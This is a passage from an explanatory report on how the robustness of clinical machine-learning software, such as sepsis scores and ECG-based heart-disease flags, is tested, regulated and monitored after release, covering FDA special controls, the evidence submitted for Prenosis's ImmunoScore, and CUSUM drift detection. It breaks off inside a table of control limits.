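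Such a formula doesn't help when P(Y given X) changes in an unknown way. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 for use with its electronic health records, was vulnerable to such a change because antibiotics were among its predictors. An antibiotic order usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection, but how strongly the order indicates infection depends on local prescribing habits. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this use of antibiotics among the possible reasons for the model's poor results.

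Faults in the data pipeline can be hard to notice because the wrong values may look reasonable. A normal lactate of 1 millimole per litre equals 9 milligrams per decilitre. If the laboratory switches to the second unit and nobody updates the software, it reads a healthy patient's result as 9 millimoles per litre. That value is plausible for someone in septic shock, so a check for impossible values would not catch the error. Missing results can also cause errors, because doctors often skip a lactate test when the patient looks well, and a model can learn to treat a missing result as reassuring. If a broken interface drops the results, sick patients have missing values too, and the model may underestimate their risk. Two systems can also use the same field name for different data. The FDA gives the example of a hospital and a manufacturer that both label a field "sex", when one records sex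 at birth and the other records self-reported sex.

### Independent data from several sites

The most direct test is to run the finished software on patients from hospitals that played no part in its development. The lifecycle draft guidance generally recommends this, along with a description of how the manufacturer kept the test data from the developers. The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate for judging whether the data represent the intended patients, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate. A mix of settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital, may give a more representative sample. The FDA may also want a higher proportion of US patients than for other devices, since a model can learn patterns from foreign medical practice that don't apply in the United States.

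Testing at new sites can reveal the combined effect of every difference between hospitals, including differences nobody thought to look for. It also covers changes in P(Y given X), because the test data include outcomes under local practice. But a poor result at one site doesn't identify the cause.

Testing at three sites will often miss an uncommon problem. If one hospital in ten has some feature that breaks the software, such as an unusual laboratory system, the chance that three randomly chosen hospitals all lack it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. With 20 hospitals, the chance falls to 12%. Good results at three sites can show that a product can work outside the hospital where it was developed, but they are weak evidence that it will work almost everywhere.

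### The Epic sepsis model at new hospitals

Epic's sepsis model shows why testing at other hospitals matters and how much the result depends on the way researchers count. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of it covering 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. At the alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

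Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for external validations of the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good. A developer who had tested only at the hospital with the highest result would have had no reason to expect such poor results elsewhere.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, an ensemble of decision trees, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. The inputs listed in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* still include medications given and nurses' assessments, as well as vital signs and laboratory values, so local habits can still affect the score. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version, while more than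 100 health care organisations still had the original.

Wong and colleagues evaluated the second version on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four US health systems, using scores that the software had calculated live every 15 minutes. For comparison, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
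|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better at every site than the first, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the thresholds show that a score of 30 means different things at different sites, even after local tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

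The differences in positive predictive value reflect the model's false positive rate as well as the prevalence of sepsis. MetroHealth had the lowest prevalence but a higher value than Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth, against 17% at Michigan. If the rate at MetroHealth had also been 17%, its positive predictive value would have been about 6%. The rates likely differ because referral centres have many very ill patients without sepsis, who are harder to tell apart from patients with it.

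The last row of the table covers patients whom the analysis left out. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available, because those scores varied a lot. They therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients accounted for 30.1% of all sepsis encounters at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. That may be too harsh, since no software could have given much warning for them, but a hospital needs the lower figure to estimate how many of its sepsis patients the alert will help.

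The FDA warns about the same effect in software that rejects poor-quality inputs. It describes two hypothetical skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs appears more accurate, possibly because some of the rejected photographs were of good quality but hard to diagnose. The draft recommends reporting the share of cases rejected and recalculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong.

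Results also depend on whether the analysis counts encounters or individual scores. When Wong and colleagues judged each encounter, the positive predictive value at Michigan was 13%. When they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, it was 2%, and staff would have had to evaluate 69 alerts for each correct one. A product's labelling could truthfully quote either figure. Counting every score also produces many results from the same patient (a median of 93 at Michigan), and the FDA points out that confidence intervals come out too narrow if the analysis treats them as independent.

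The study is limited as evidence of robustness for two reasons. Each hospital had tuned the model on its own earlier patients, so the results show how well local tuning works, not how well a fixed model transfers to a new hospital. The second version was also triggering real alerts during the study, while the first ran silently. An alert could look right because it prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. It could also look wrong because early treatment prevented sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, which suggests that neither effect was large, though the two could have partly canceled out.

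### Subgroups by site and equipment

A subgroup analysis divides the test results by a recorded characteristic, such as the hospital or the model of ECG machine, and calculates performance for each group. It needs no new patients and can reveal a weakness that does not show up in the overall figure.

The usual difficulty is that a subgroup has too few patients. If the heart-disease flag detects 20 of the 25 patients with disease who were tested on one brand of machine, its estimated true-positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The flag could have a serious problem on that brand or none at all. The FDA wants a subgroup analysis to have adequate statistical power only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about the group. Otherwise it asks for "reasonable numbers of patients", so a manufacturer can submit results as imprecise as these. Testing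 many subgroups can also suggest problems that don't exist, because a few will look bad by chance.

Subgroup analysis also fails when the development and test data share the same flaw. In one of the FDA's examples, photographs of melanoma contain a ruler and photographs of harmless moles don't. A model can then score well by recognising rulers. Comparing photographs with and without a ruler can expose this only if the data include harmless moles photographed next to a ruler. Subgroup analysis also can't cover a machine that came onto the market after the developer collected the data.

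### Input perturbation tests

In an input perturbation test, the developer creates the missing conditions artificially. For the sepsis score, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Take patient records that the developers haven't used, with known outcomes.
2. Choose a change that could happen in practice, such as losing all lactate results for six hours.
3. Apply the change to every record and run the software again.
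4. Count how many patients cross the alert threshold in either direction, and recalculate the true-positive rate and the false alarms.

The developer knows exactly what changed, so this test is better than a multi-site study at identifying causes. It is also easy to repeat for hundreds of changes. The FDA mentions image rotation, light intensity and random noise as changes that can affect an image classification model, and expects the problem to be common in software that uses an ordinary smartphone camera, such as apps that analyse skin lesions. For software that can't produce an output when an input is lost, the FDA also recommends in the draft that the labelling explain the potential impact.

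The test covers only the changes that someone thought of, and it can create unrealistic patients. Raising the heart rate while leaving blood pressure and temperature alone may produce a combination that rarely occurs, so a strange output for it may not matter. Deleting lactate results at random imitates a broken interface fairly well, but not a hospital that orders fewer tests, because doctors there would still test the patients who looked sickest. The test also misses changes in P(Y given X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs.

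The paraphrase probe in the FDA's discussion paper is a test of this kind for language models, and researchers have already run similar ones. In *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They added typing errors and extra spaces, removed references to gender, or made the language more uncertain or dramatic. Four models given the altered messages, including GPT-4, recommended managing the problem at home 7 to 9 per cent more often. Newer models have replaced those four, so the figure is a poor guide to a product sold today, but the same design would work on newer models.

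An outside advisory committee to the FDA recommended that the evaluation of a generative AI device before sale include its repeatability, its error and hallucination rates, and the results of stress tests. The committee also noted that a manufacturer may struggle to supply this information if the device runs on another company's general-purpose model.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational modelling and simulation in device submissions is an older precedent. It covers models based on physics or physiology, such as a simulation of the stress on a heart valve, where an engineer has to estimate inputs like blood pressure and tissue stiffness. Under the guidance, evidence that a simulation is credible can include how strongly its outputs respond to those inputs and how uncertain the inputs are. The amount of evidence depends on how much the simulation influences a decision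 and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

That guidance excludes standalone machine learning models, so a manufacturer of a sepsis score can't rely on it directly. The two kinds of model also differ in how easily their responses can be judged. An engineer can often use physics to judge whether a simulated valve responds sensibly to higher pressure, but nobody has an equation for how much sepsis risk should rise when the heart rate goes up by ten beats a minute. The guidance does show that the FDA already has experience reviewing how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and scaling the work to the consequences of an error.

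### Repeatability and reproducibility studies

Perturbation tests use changes invented by the tester, while a precision study measures the variation that occurs when people use the device. The FDA uses the term "precision study" for studies of repeatability and for studies of reproducibility, in which different operators and devices measure the same patient.

Suppose three nurses each record an ECG from the same resting patient, and the software estimates the probability of disease as 0.42, 0.47 and 0.55. The mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, or 14% of the mean (the coefficient of variation). If the software flags patients above 0.50, this patient's result depends on which nurse recorded the ECG. The same variation would not change the recommendation for a patient whose mean was 0.10, so a manufacturer should report how often the recommendation changes as well as the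 standard deviation.

These studies are fairly cheap because they don't require a reference standard, such as a confirmed diagnosis of heart disease. For the same reason, they can't detect software that is consistently wrong. The FDA accepts that such a study isn't possible for some devices. Repeating an X-ray only to test software exposes a patient to extra radiation. The condition of a patient with possible sepsis changes from hour to hour, so a difference between two readings may not come from the software.

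### Worst-case evaluation over hypothetical shifts

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) proposes a method that searches a single dataset for the patients on whom a model would do worst. The alternatives have drawbacks, since collecting data from many hospitals is expensive and varying one input at a time misses changes in how doctors behave. The FDA funded the work, and the paper presents the agency's reviewers as possible users.

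The user first divides the variables. Some, called Z, must keep their distribution, and others, called W, may change. To study a change in how often doctors order a laboratory test, Z could be the patients' demographics and whether they have sepsis, and W whether the doctor ordered the test. The user also chooses a proportion of patients, 1 − α. The method then estimates the model's expected error for each combination of W and Z, written μ(W, Z), and selects the patients with the highest expected error, taking the same proportion from every group defined by Z. Formally, it calculates

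R = max over h of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α), where E[h(W, Z) given Z] = 1 − α.

Here E is an average over patients, and h is 1 for a patient in the selection and 0 for a patient outside it. The condition on the right keeps the mix of patients fixed. Without it, the search might pick the oldest patients, and the result would describe a different population instead of a different testing habit. A proportion of 1 selects everyone and gives the ordinary error, while smaller proportions allow more extreme changes.

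Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a sepsis model trained on emergency department records from one hospital, where 2.1% of 278,947 encounters involved sepsis. They evaluated it on 10,000 held-out patients. Doctors ordered the laboratory test for 11% of patients at this hospital and 23% at a second hospital in the same network, which had similar patients. The worst-case selection reached the second hospital's rate at a proportion of 0.39. At that proportion, the model's accuracy as estimated from the first hospital's data alone was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

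Using the method, the researchers also found signs that the model did worse because the link between having sepsis and getting the test became weaker, so they expect it to deteriorate in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. Its performance fell only slightly even when the testing rate doubled. A second model, which they had trained to withstand such changes, did significantly better than the first only in the most extreme selections, of 10% of the patients or fewer.

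This result is promising, but it comes from one comparison between two related hospitals that used accuracy as the measure. With sepsis at 2.1%, software that never raised an alert would be about 98% accurate. The method works with other measures of error, and a reviewer of a sepsis score should choose one that gives more weight to missed cases.

The proportion is also harder to choose than the experiment suggests. The researchers could settle on 0.39 because they knew the second hospital's testing rate, which a reviewer with one dataset would not know. If the limits on the shift are too loose, the worst case becomes absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. It proposes describing each shift with a few interpretable parameters and limiting their size, so that a clinician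 can judge whether the worst case is realistic. Somebody still has to set the limits, and finding the exact worst case within them is generally computationally hard.

Methods of this kind can't evaluate conditions absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Selecting a very small share of patients also requires a large dataset, or the estimate may be too optimistic. The selected patients show the effect of a new testing policy only if Z includes everything that influenced both the doctors' decision to test and what followed. If doctors ordered the test partly because a patient looked grey and confused, and nobody recorded that, the estimate for the new policy could be wrong.

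### What recorded outcomes cannot show

The tests above can cover much of what matters for the sepsis score and the heart-disease flag, because each patient either has the condition or doesn't, and the record usually shows which. The two-drug tool recommends the drug it predicts the patient would do better on, but each record contains the outcome on only one of the drugs. Comparing the tool's outputs with recorded outcomes therefore can't show how the same patient would have done on the drug the doctor didn't prescribe.

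Suppose the tool predicts a response in 70% of patients who take drug A and 55% of similar patients who take drug B, and its developer tests it at three new hospitals. At each one, 70% of the patients on A respond and 55% of those on B. The predictions also hold in every subgroup and barely change when the developer slightly alters the inputs. The drugs could still be equally effective if doctors at all three hospitals tended to give A to patients who were fitter in ways the records don't capture. Adding more hospitals with the same prescribing habit would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove this bias.

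## Where robustness is a legal requirement

A company that wants to sell a sepsis score in the United States must show the FDA how the score behaves when some inputs are slightly wrong and when some are missing. Both tests are legally required under the special controls for this type of device, which are binding requirements in its classification. The FDA's guidance on robustness contains only recommendations. Each device type has its own special controls, so two companies with similar algorithms can face quite different obligations.

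### Three sets of special controls

The FDA (2024) created the sepsis device type on April 2, 2024, when it granted Prenosis's De Novo request for its Sepsis ImmunoScore software. The order covers the ImmunoScore and every substantially equivalent product. The FDA did not exempt the type from 510(k) review, so makers of later products must submit their evidence before selling them. The risks the FDA listed for the type include poor input data, missing inputs and a model that fails to generalise.

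The heart-disease flag belongs to a second type, which the FDA calls cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software. The first product was Viz HCM, which reads an ECG for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. The type also includes software that flags coronary artery disease. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls. By law the agency has 30 days to announce a De Novo classification in the Federal Register, but this announcement took three years. Blankenship reports that the order took effect on September 11, 2026, although the classification has applied since August 3, 2023.

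A third, older type is the adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210* defines it as software that analyses cardiovascular vital signs to predict a patient's future cardiovascular status or events, without directing therapy on its own. For example, it could warn that a patient's blood pressure will soon drop.

| | Sepsis prediction software (21 CFR 880.6316) | Cardiovascular notification software (21 CFR 870.2380) | Predictive cardiovascular indicator (21 CFR 870.2210) |
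|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Test data must represent "the range of data sources and data quality likely to be encountered" | The same wording, plus a description of the checks on signal quality | Output must be consistent across the expected range of data sources and quality |
| Altered or missing inputs | "Reproducibility of the outputs based on perturbations to the inputs"; "missing input analysis" | "Consistency of the output over the full range of inputs" | The maker describes its safeguards against user error and component failure |
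| Subgroups | Results by study site, demographic group and acquisition system | The same, with enough cases in important subsets to characterise performance | No breakdown, but the data must represent the intended patients |
| Independent test data | A test dataset "distinct" from the development dataset | At least three "geographically diverse sites", separate from the training sites | Validation on an independent dataset |
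| Monitoring after sale | A performance management plan | No plan | No plan |

Only the sepsis controls require an input perturbation test by name. This is fair in that a sepsis score combines many separate measurements, any of which may be late, absent or wrong, while an ECG flag uses a single recording. But a recording can also be noisy, and a nurse can misplace an electrode. The maker of an ECG flag could probably show consistent output "over the full range of inputs" with the recordings it already has, without adding noise.

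The rules on test sites look the wrong way round, because they are stricter for cardiovascular notification software than for sepsis software. The lifecycle draft guidance only suggests testing at three sites. Cardiovascular notification software must be tested at three sites, none of which supplied its training data. Sepsis software has no minimum number of test sites. Its maker could test it on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, if the FDA's reviewers accepted those patients as representative. Yet the uneven results of Epic's first model suggest that sepsis software needs testing at new sites at least as much as cardiovascular notification software does.

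None of the three sets of controls specifies a passing threshold. A maker of sepsis software must set performance goals that are "clinically justified", and a maker of cardiovascular software must justify its goals based on the risks of follow-up testing. The maker therefore proposes a standard, and the FDA decides whether to accept it. Unlike the guidance, the law requires companies to run the tests and report them, but it doesn't specify how much a score may change when the inputs change.

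The cardiovascular controls also require enough test cases from "subsets defined by clinically relevant confounders". As in the machine learning principles, these confounders are recorded factors that can distort a performance test, such as another heart disease, so the requirement doesn't cover unmeasured confounding.

### What Prenosis submitted

The ImmunoScore is an example of how these obligations work in practice. Clinicians order it like a laboratory test, for patients who already have a blood culture ordered because of suspected sepsis. The software takes up to 22 inputs and returns a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories (low, medium, high or very high). Twelve inputs are required. If any of the other ten is missing, the software imputes (estimates) it from the remaining inputs and the training data.

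Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients and set a goal of at least 0.75 for its AUROC in the validation study. The model reached 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86), according to the FDA's decision summary as reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*. Sepsis was present or developed within 24 hours in 3% of patients in the low-risk group, 13% in the medium-risk group, 37% in the high-risk group and 70% in the very-high-risk group.

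The FDA's summary lists two of the three validation hospitals as tuning sites, although it also describes all three as independent of the sites used for training and tuning. The two hospitals, in Chicago and in Royal Oak, Michigan, together supplied 180 of the 366 tuning patients. Prenosis used the tuning data to decide whether the algorithm needed more training. If the tuning and validation patients were different people, this satisfies the special control, which requires only distinct datasets. Still, only the Boston hospital, with about half of the validation patients, was entirely new to the developers.

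Physicians judged 164 patients to have sepsis, but only 151 of them appear in the four risk categories, possibly because the software gives no score when a compulsory input is missing. The software placed 124 of the 151 in the high or very high category, a true-positive rate of 82% if we treat those two categories as a positive result. Counting the 13 uncategorized patients as missed cases lowers the rate to 76%.

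#### Errors in the inputs

For the perturbation test, Prenosis simulated 1,000 versions of each patient's inputs, with errors of the size that can occur in routine measurement. It took most of the error limits for laboratory tests from federal quality standards and the rest from published studies. Lactate could be off by 15%, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) by 30%, temperature by 1 °C and systolic blood pressure by 15.6 mm Hg.

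The added errors barely changed how well the software ranked patients. Innolitics reports a median AUROC of 0.81 across the simulations, the same as without added errors, with 95% of the simulated values between 0.80 and 0.82. Prenosis also tested a consistent error in one input at a time, such as from a blood pressure cuff that always reads high. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, stayed above 0.96 for every input.

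Individual patients' scores were less consistent than these averages suggest. The typical standard deviation was about 1 point for scores near either end of the scale, but 6 or 7 points in the middle. A patient whose scores average 28, with a standard deviation of 6, would score above 30.6, the boundary between medium and high risk, about a third of the time if the errors are normally distributed. The FDA's summary reports how widely the scores spread, but not how often ordinary measurement error changes a patient's risk category, even though doctors act on the category.

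The size of the errors tested also limits what the test can reveal. A properly working laboratory may produce a 15% error in lactate, but if the laboratory changes units and nobody updates the software, the value is multiplied by nine. The special control doesn't specify which perturbations to use, so a maker can comply by testing only small errors.

Prenosis did test one larger change in the conditions of use. The validation study used frozen blood samples for two of the inputs, but hospitals will normally use fresh ones. When the company substituted fresh measurements of procalcitonin, another marker of infection, 3 of 106 patients changed category. All three moved by one step and had scores close to a boundary. Developers can foresee this kind of change and test it at little expense.

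#### Missing inputs

The evidence on missing inputs is more worrying. Prenosis took 305 patients who had all 22 inputs, 90 of them with sepsis, then deleted either five or all ten optional inputs and had the software impute them. The first row below combines the high and very high categories, and the FDA's summary gives the underlying counts.

| | All inputs present | Five imputed | Ten imputed |
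|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis placed in the high or very high category | 76 of 90 (84%) | 66 of 90 (73%) | 56 of 90 (62%) |
| Sepsis among patients in the low category | 2 of 78 (3%) | 4 of 95 (4%) | 8 of 111 (7%) |
| Sepsis among patients in the medium category (95% confidence interval) | 16% (9–27%) | 28% (18–40%) | 35% (24–47%) |
| Sepsis among patients in the very high category (95% confidence interval) | 59% (33–82%) | 67% (38–88%) | 60% (26–88%) |

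With all ten inputs imputed, 222 of the 305 patients kept their category. Of the 83 who changed, 76 moved to a lower one, including six who went from high to low. The errors therefore mostly understate risk, and a doctor who sees "medium" for a patient with several missing results should read it as closer to "high".

The FDA concluded that the score still met its criteria in these scenarios. One criterion was that the confidence intervals for the medium and very high categories should not overlap, but in the FDA's own figures they do, slightly with five inputs imputed and widely with ten. This is partly due to small numbers, since only 10 patients remained in the very high category in the most extreme case. That case is also artificial, because no patient in the study data lacked more than seven inputs. But most patients lacked between one and five, so the scenario with five imputed inputs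 is plausible.

An analysis of inputs that were actually missing was more reassuring. Among patients with three or more imputed inputs, 1 of 77 in the low category had sepsis. These patients had probably looked healthier than the 305, so the analysis is a good guide to how the software performs in ordinary use, but not when a laboratory interface fails.

#### The order of the scores

The last non-clinical control requires monotonicity, meaning that a higher score must go with a higher risk. Prenosis divided the scale into eight bands, and the observed share of patients with sepsis rose from 1% in the lowest to 70% in the highest. The control doesn't require calibration, and the ImmunoScore isn't calibrated. A score of 50 corresponds to a probability of sepsis below 50%, and the labelling warns clinicians not to read the score as a probability. Monotonicity is adequate for sorting patients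 into categories, but a hospital that used the number itself to set an alert threshold could easily choose a poor one.

The special controls led to a deletion test that lets an outsider see a weakness the overall AUROC does not show. They did not make the FDA or the company point out the weakness.

### What the public gets to see

Viz HCM's decision summary is more open about hospitals and less open about equipment. The software found 199 of 291 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, or 68%, and correctly left 99% of the others unflagged. The results by site varied:

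| Hospital | Patients with the disease | True-positive rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's, Boston | 111 | 74% (65–81%) |
| Massachusetts General, Boston | 107 | 70% (61–78%) |
| Salem Hospital | 73 | 58% (46–68%) |

The intervals overlap, so chance may account for some of the gap. The software also found 75% of the men with the disease but only 61% of the women. The controls require a maker to report such differences but don't limit their size.

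All three hospitals are in eastern Massachusetts, though they include both academic and community settings and serve different local populations. The FDA still granted the request, and in the same decision required later makers to use at least three "geographically diverse" sites. If later makers take Viz HCM as their model, the requirement is weaker than its wording suggests.

The study also excluded ECGs with a corrupt lead, so it is weaker evidence of how the software performs on poor recordings. The company analysed performance by make and model of ECG machine, but the FDA's summary omits the results, which would matter most to a hospital about to buy new machines. Similarly, Prenosis supplied subgroup analyses for the ImmunoScore by age, sex, race and study site, but the public summary doesn't show the figures.

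The Viz HCM summary handles prevalence well. In the study sample, 89% of flagged patients had the disease, because the company had deliberately included many patients with it. The FDA instead reports a positive predictive value of 14%, based on a realistic prevalence of 2 in 1,000.

Most summaries contain less than these two. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the public documents for 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2023, and found detailed performance results for 46% of them. Only 3.6% of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the study, and 18% reported their age. The full submissions are confidential, so a maker may have done tests that its summary doesn't mention. But hospitals choose products based on what they can read, and for about half of these devices they could not have checked even the basic performance.

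### Sepsis scores that the special controls don't reach

Special controls apply only to products that go through the FDA. When the agency authorised the ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using early-detection tools for sepsis without FDA review. The database entry *FDA Product Code SAK* lists two submissions under the sepsis type, from Prenosis and Bayesian Health. Epic's second sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals use, is not listed. The strictest American rules on robustness therefore cover a small part of the sepsis software in use.

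A different federal rule does cover software like Epic's. The health department runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare's payment rules push hospitals towards certified products. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive decision support tool with its certified record system has had to give users 31 items of information about the tool, including a description of any validation on outside data. The developer must also analyse the tool's risks under eight headings, one of which is robustness, and publish a summary of how it manages those risks.

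The rule is legally binding but requires little. Developers may state that external validation results are not available, and the rule does not prescribe a perturbation test, a number of sites or a level of performance. Its strength is that it applies whether or not the tool is a medical device. It may not last, because in December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, often called the model card rules, as part of a wider cut to the certification programme.

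### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes the broadest legal duty. Under Article 15, a high-risk AI system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The provider must state the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. Medical software counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

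Article 15 does not yet bind medical devices. Under the Act as passed, it applies to them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later, the Commission proposed revising device law so that the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. If that proposal became law unchanged, Article 15 might never apply to a sepsis score as its drafters intended.

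In Great Britain, the binding rules are older and more general. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 incorporate a European requirement that manufacturers design programmable systems for repeatability, reliability and performance in their intended use, but they do not mention machine learning. The MHRA's machine learning principles are non-binding guidance. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

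Health Canada published guidance on machine learning devices in February 2025. It covers the product from design to monitoring after sale and stresses that the data should represent the Canadian population, including by sex and gender. The guidance is not law, but a company that ignores it takes some risk, because the department can refuse a licence to a device in the higher risk classes if the evidence of safety and effectiveness is inadequate.

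| Rule | Status | Who does the testing | Which changes it names | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US special controls | Law, by device type | The manufacturer, before sale | For sepsis software: input errors and missing inputs, with results by site, patient group and equipment | In part, through FDA summaries and labelling |
| US health record certification | Law for certified products; removal proposed | The record developer analyses the risks of the tools it supplies | None in detail | Tool information goes to users; a summary of risk management is public |
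| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable to medical devices | The provider, with review by an outside body | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Accuracy figures go to users in the instructions |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Law, not specific to AI | The manufacturer | None in detail | No general duty to publish |
| Health Canada's 2025 guidance | Guidance | The manufacturer | Differences between patient groups, and changes after sale | No duty to publish |

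In each system, the company that profits from the product also tests it, or at least chooses the tests. An outside reviewer may ask for more but normally works from the company's data. The systems differ more in how specific the duties are. The European requirement to be "as resilient as possible" could be disputed at length, whereas it is easy to check whether an American sepsis software maker has a missing-input analysis in its file. The European wording covers far more, including faults that nobody listed in advance, and would apply to every high-risk product at once. The FDA writes its controls for one device type at a time, usually around the first product that applies, so a sepsis score needs a perturbation test and an ECG flag does not.

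## How changes after clearance are monitored and controlled

Most of the special controls concern tests that a manufacturer runs before sale, but patients and equipment can change afterwards. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's first sepsis model because it was raising spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) attributed the problem to changes in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model had not changed, and Epic could not have tested it on such patients before releasing it in 2018.

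Slower changes, such as an ageing local population, can do similar damage. Clinicians' behaviour changes too. After months of false alarms, nurses may respond more slowly to sepsis alerts, so patients benefit less even though the score's accuracy has not changed.

Users may not notice when the software's performance declines. In the lifecycle draft guidance, the FDA warns that this is more likely when the software is part of a highly automated process, or when it gives a prognosis and different professionals handle the follow-up. For example, if the software doesn't flag a patient and a cardiologist elsewhere later finds heart disease, the doctor who ordered the ECG may never learn of it.

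### What a monitoring plan contains, and when it is compulsory

The FDA suggests in the draft that a monitoring plan describe how the manufacturer will collect and analyse data to detect changes in performance, and how it will watch for their likely causes, such as new patient groups or corrupted inputs. The plan should also cover how the manufacturer will deploy updates and corrections in good time and tell users what it found. The plan doesn't replace the legal duty to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

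Whether a manufacturer has to submit such a plan depends mainly on the route to market.

| Marketing submission | Status of the monitoring plan |
|---|---|
| 510(k) | Generally optional, unless it is a special control for the device type |
| De Novo request | The FDA may find a plan necessary and make it a special control for the new device type |
| Premarket approval | The FDA may make a plan a condition of approval |

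The FDA says that manufacturers should have a monitoring plan in any case, as part of their quality system (the internal procedures for designing, making and correcting a device). But it generally doesn't check whether they comply with the quality system rules when it reviews a 510(k). According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), more than 96% of AI-enabled devices go through 510(k) review. For most products, the agency may therefore not see a monitoring plan before sale unless the manufacturer volunteers one. A new sepsis score is an exception because its special controls require a plan, while those for the heart-disease flag don't.

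### A drift monitor, step by step

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a model's data or performance after release. A common way to detect it is a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small prediction errors until their total is too large to explain by chance.

Suppose a hospital calculates a sepsis score for 500 patients a week. The predicted risks add up to 20, so the hospital should expect about 20 cases. Even if the predictions are right on average, the actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4. The hospital wants to know if the score starts to underestimate risk, so each week it does the following:

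1. Subtract the expected number of cases from the observed number.
2. Subtract an allowance of 2 cases, so that small chance excesses don't build up.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Investigate if the total exceeds a control limit, here 16.

The running total in week t is S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + observed − expected − 2). The allowance of 2 is half the increase that the hospital most wants to detect, which is 4 extra cases a week.

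After week 4, the hospital treats more patients on chemotherapy. Many of them can't raise their white cell count when they have an infection, so the score underestimates their risk. The true average rises to 24 cases a week, while the predictions still add up to 20.

| Week | Observed cases | Observed − 20 − 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
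| 4 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 27 | +5 | 8 |
| 8 | 23 | +1 | 9 |
| 9 | 21 | −1 | 8 |
| 10 | 26 | +4 | 12 |
| 11 | 24 | +2 | 14 |
| 12 | 25 | +3 | 17: alarm |

None of these weeks looks alarming by itself. Chance alone would produce a week as bad as week 7 about every five months. The total passes the limit in the eighth week after the change, and by then the hospital has had 33 more cases than the score predicted.

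A lower limit would have triggered the alarm sooner but also caused more false alarms. The figures below come from a standard approximation that treats the weekly errors as independent and normally distributed.

| Control limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise of 4 cases a week | False alarms a year across 700 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 years | 6 weeks | About 310 |
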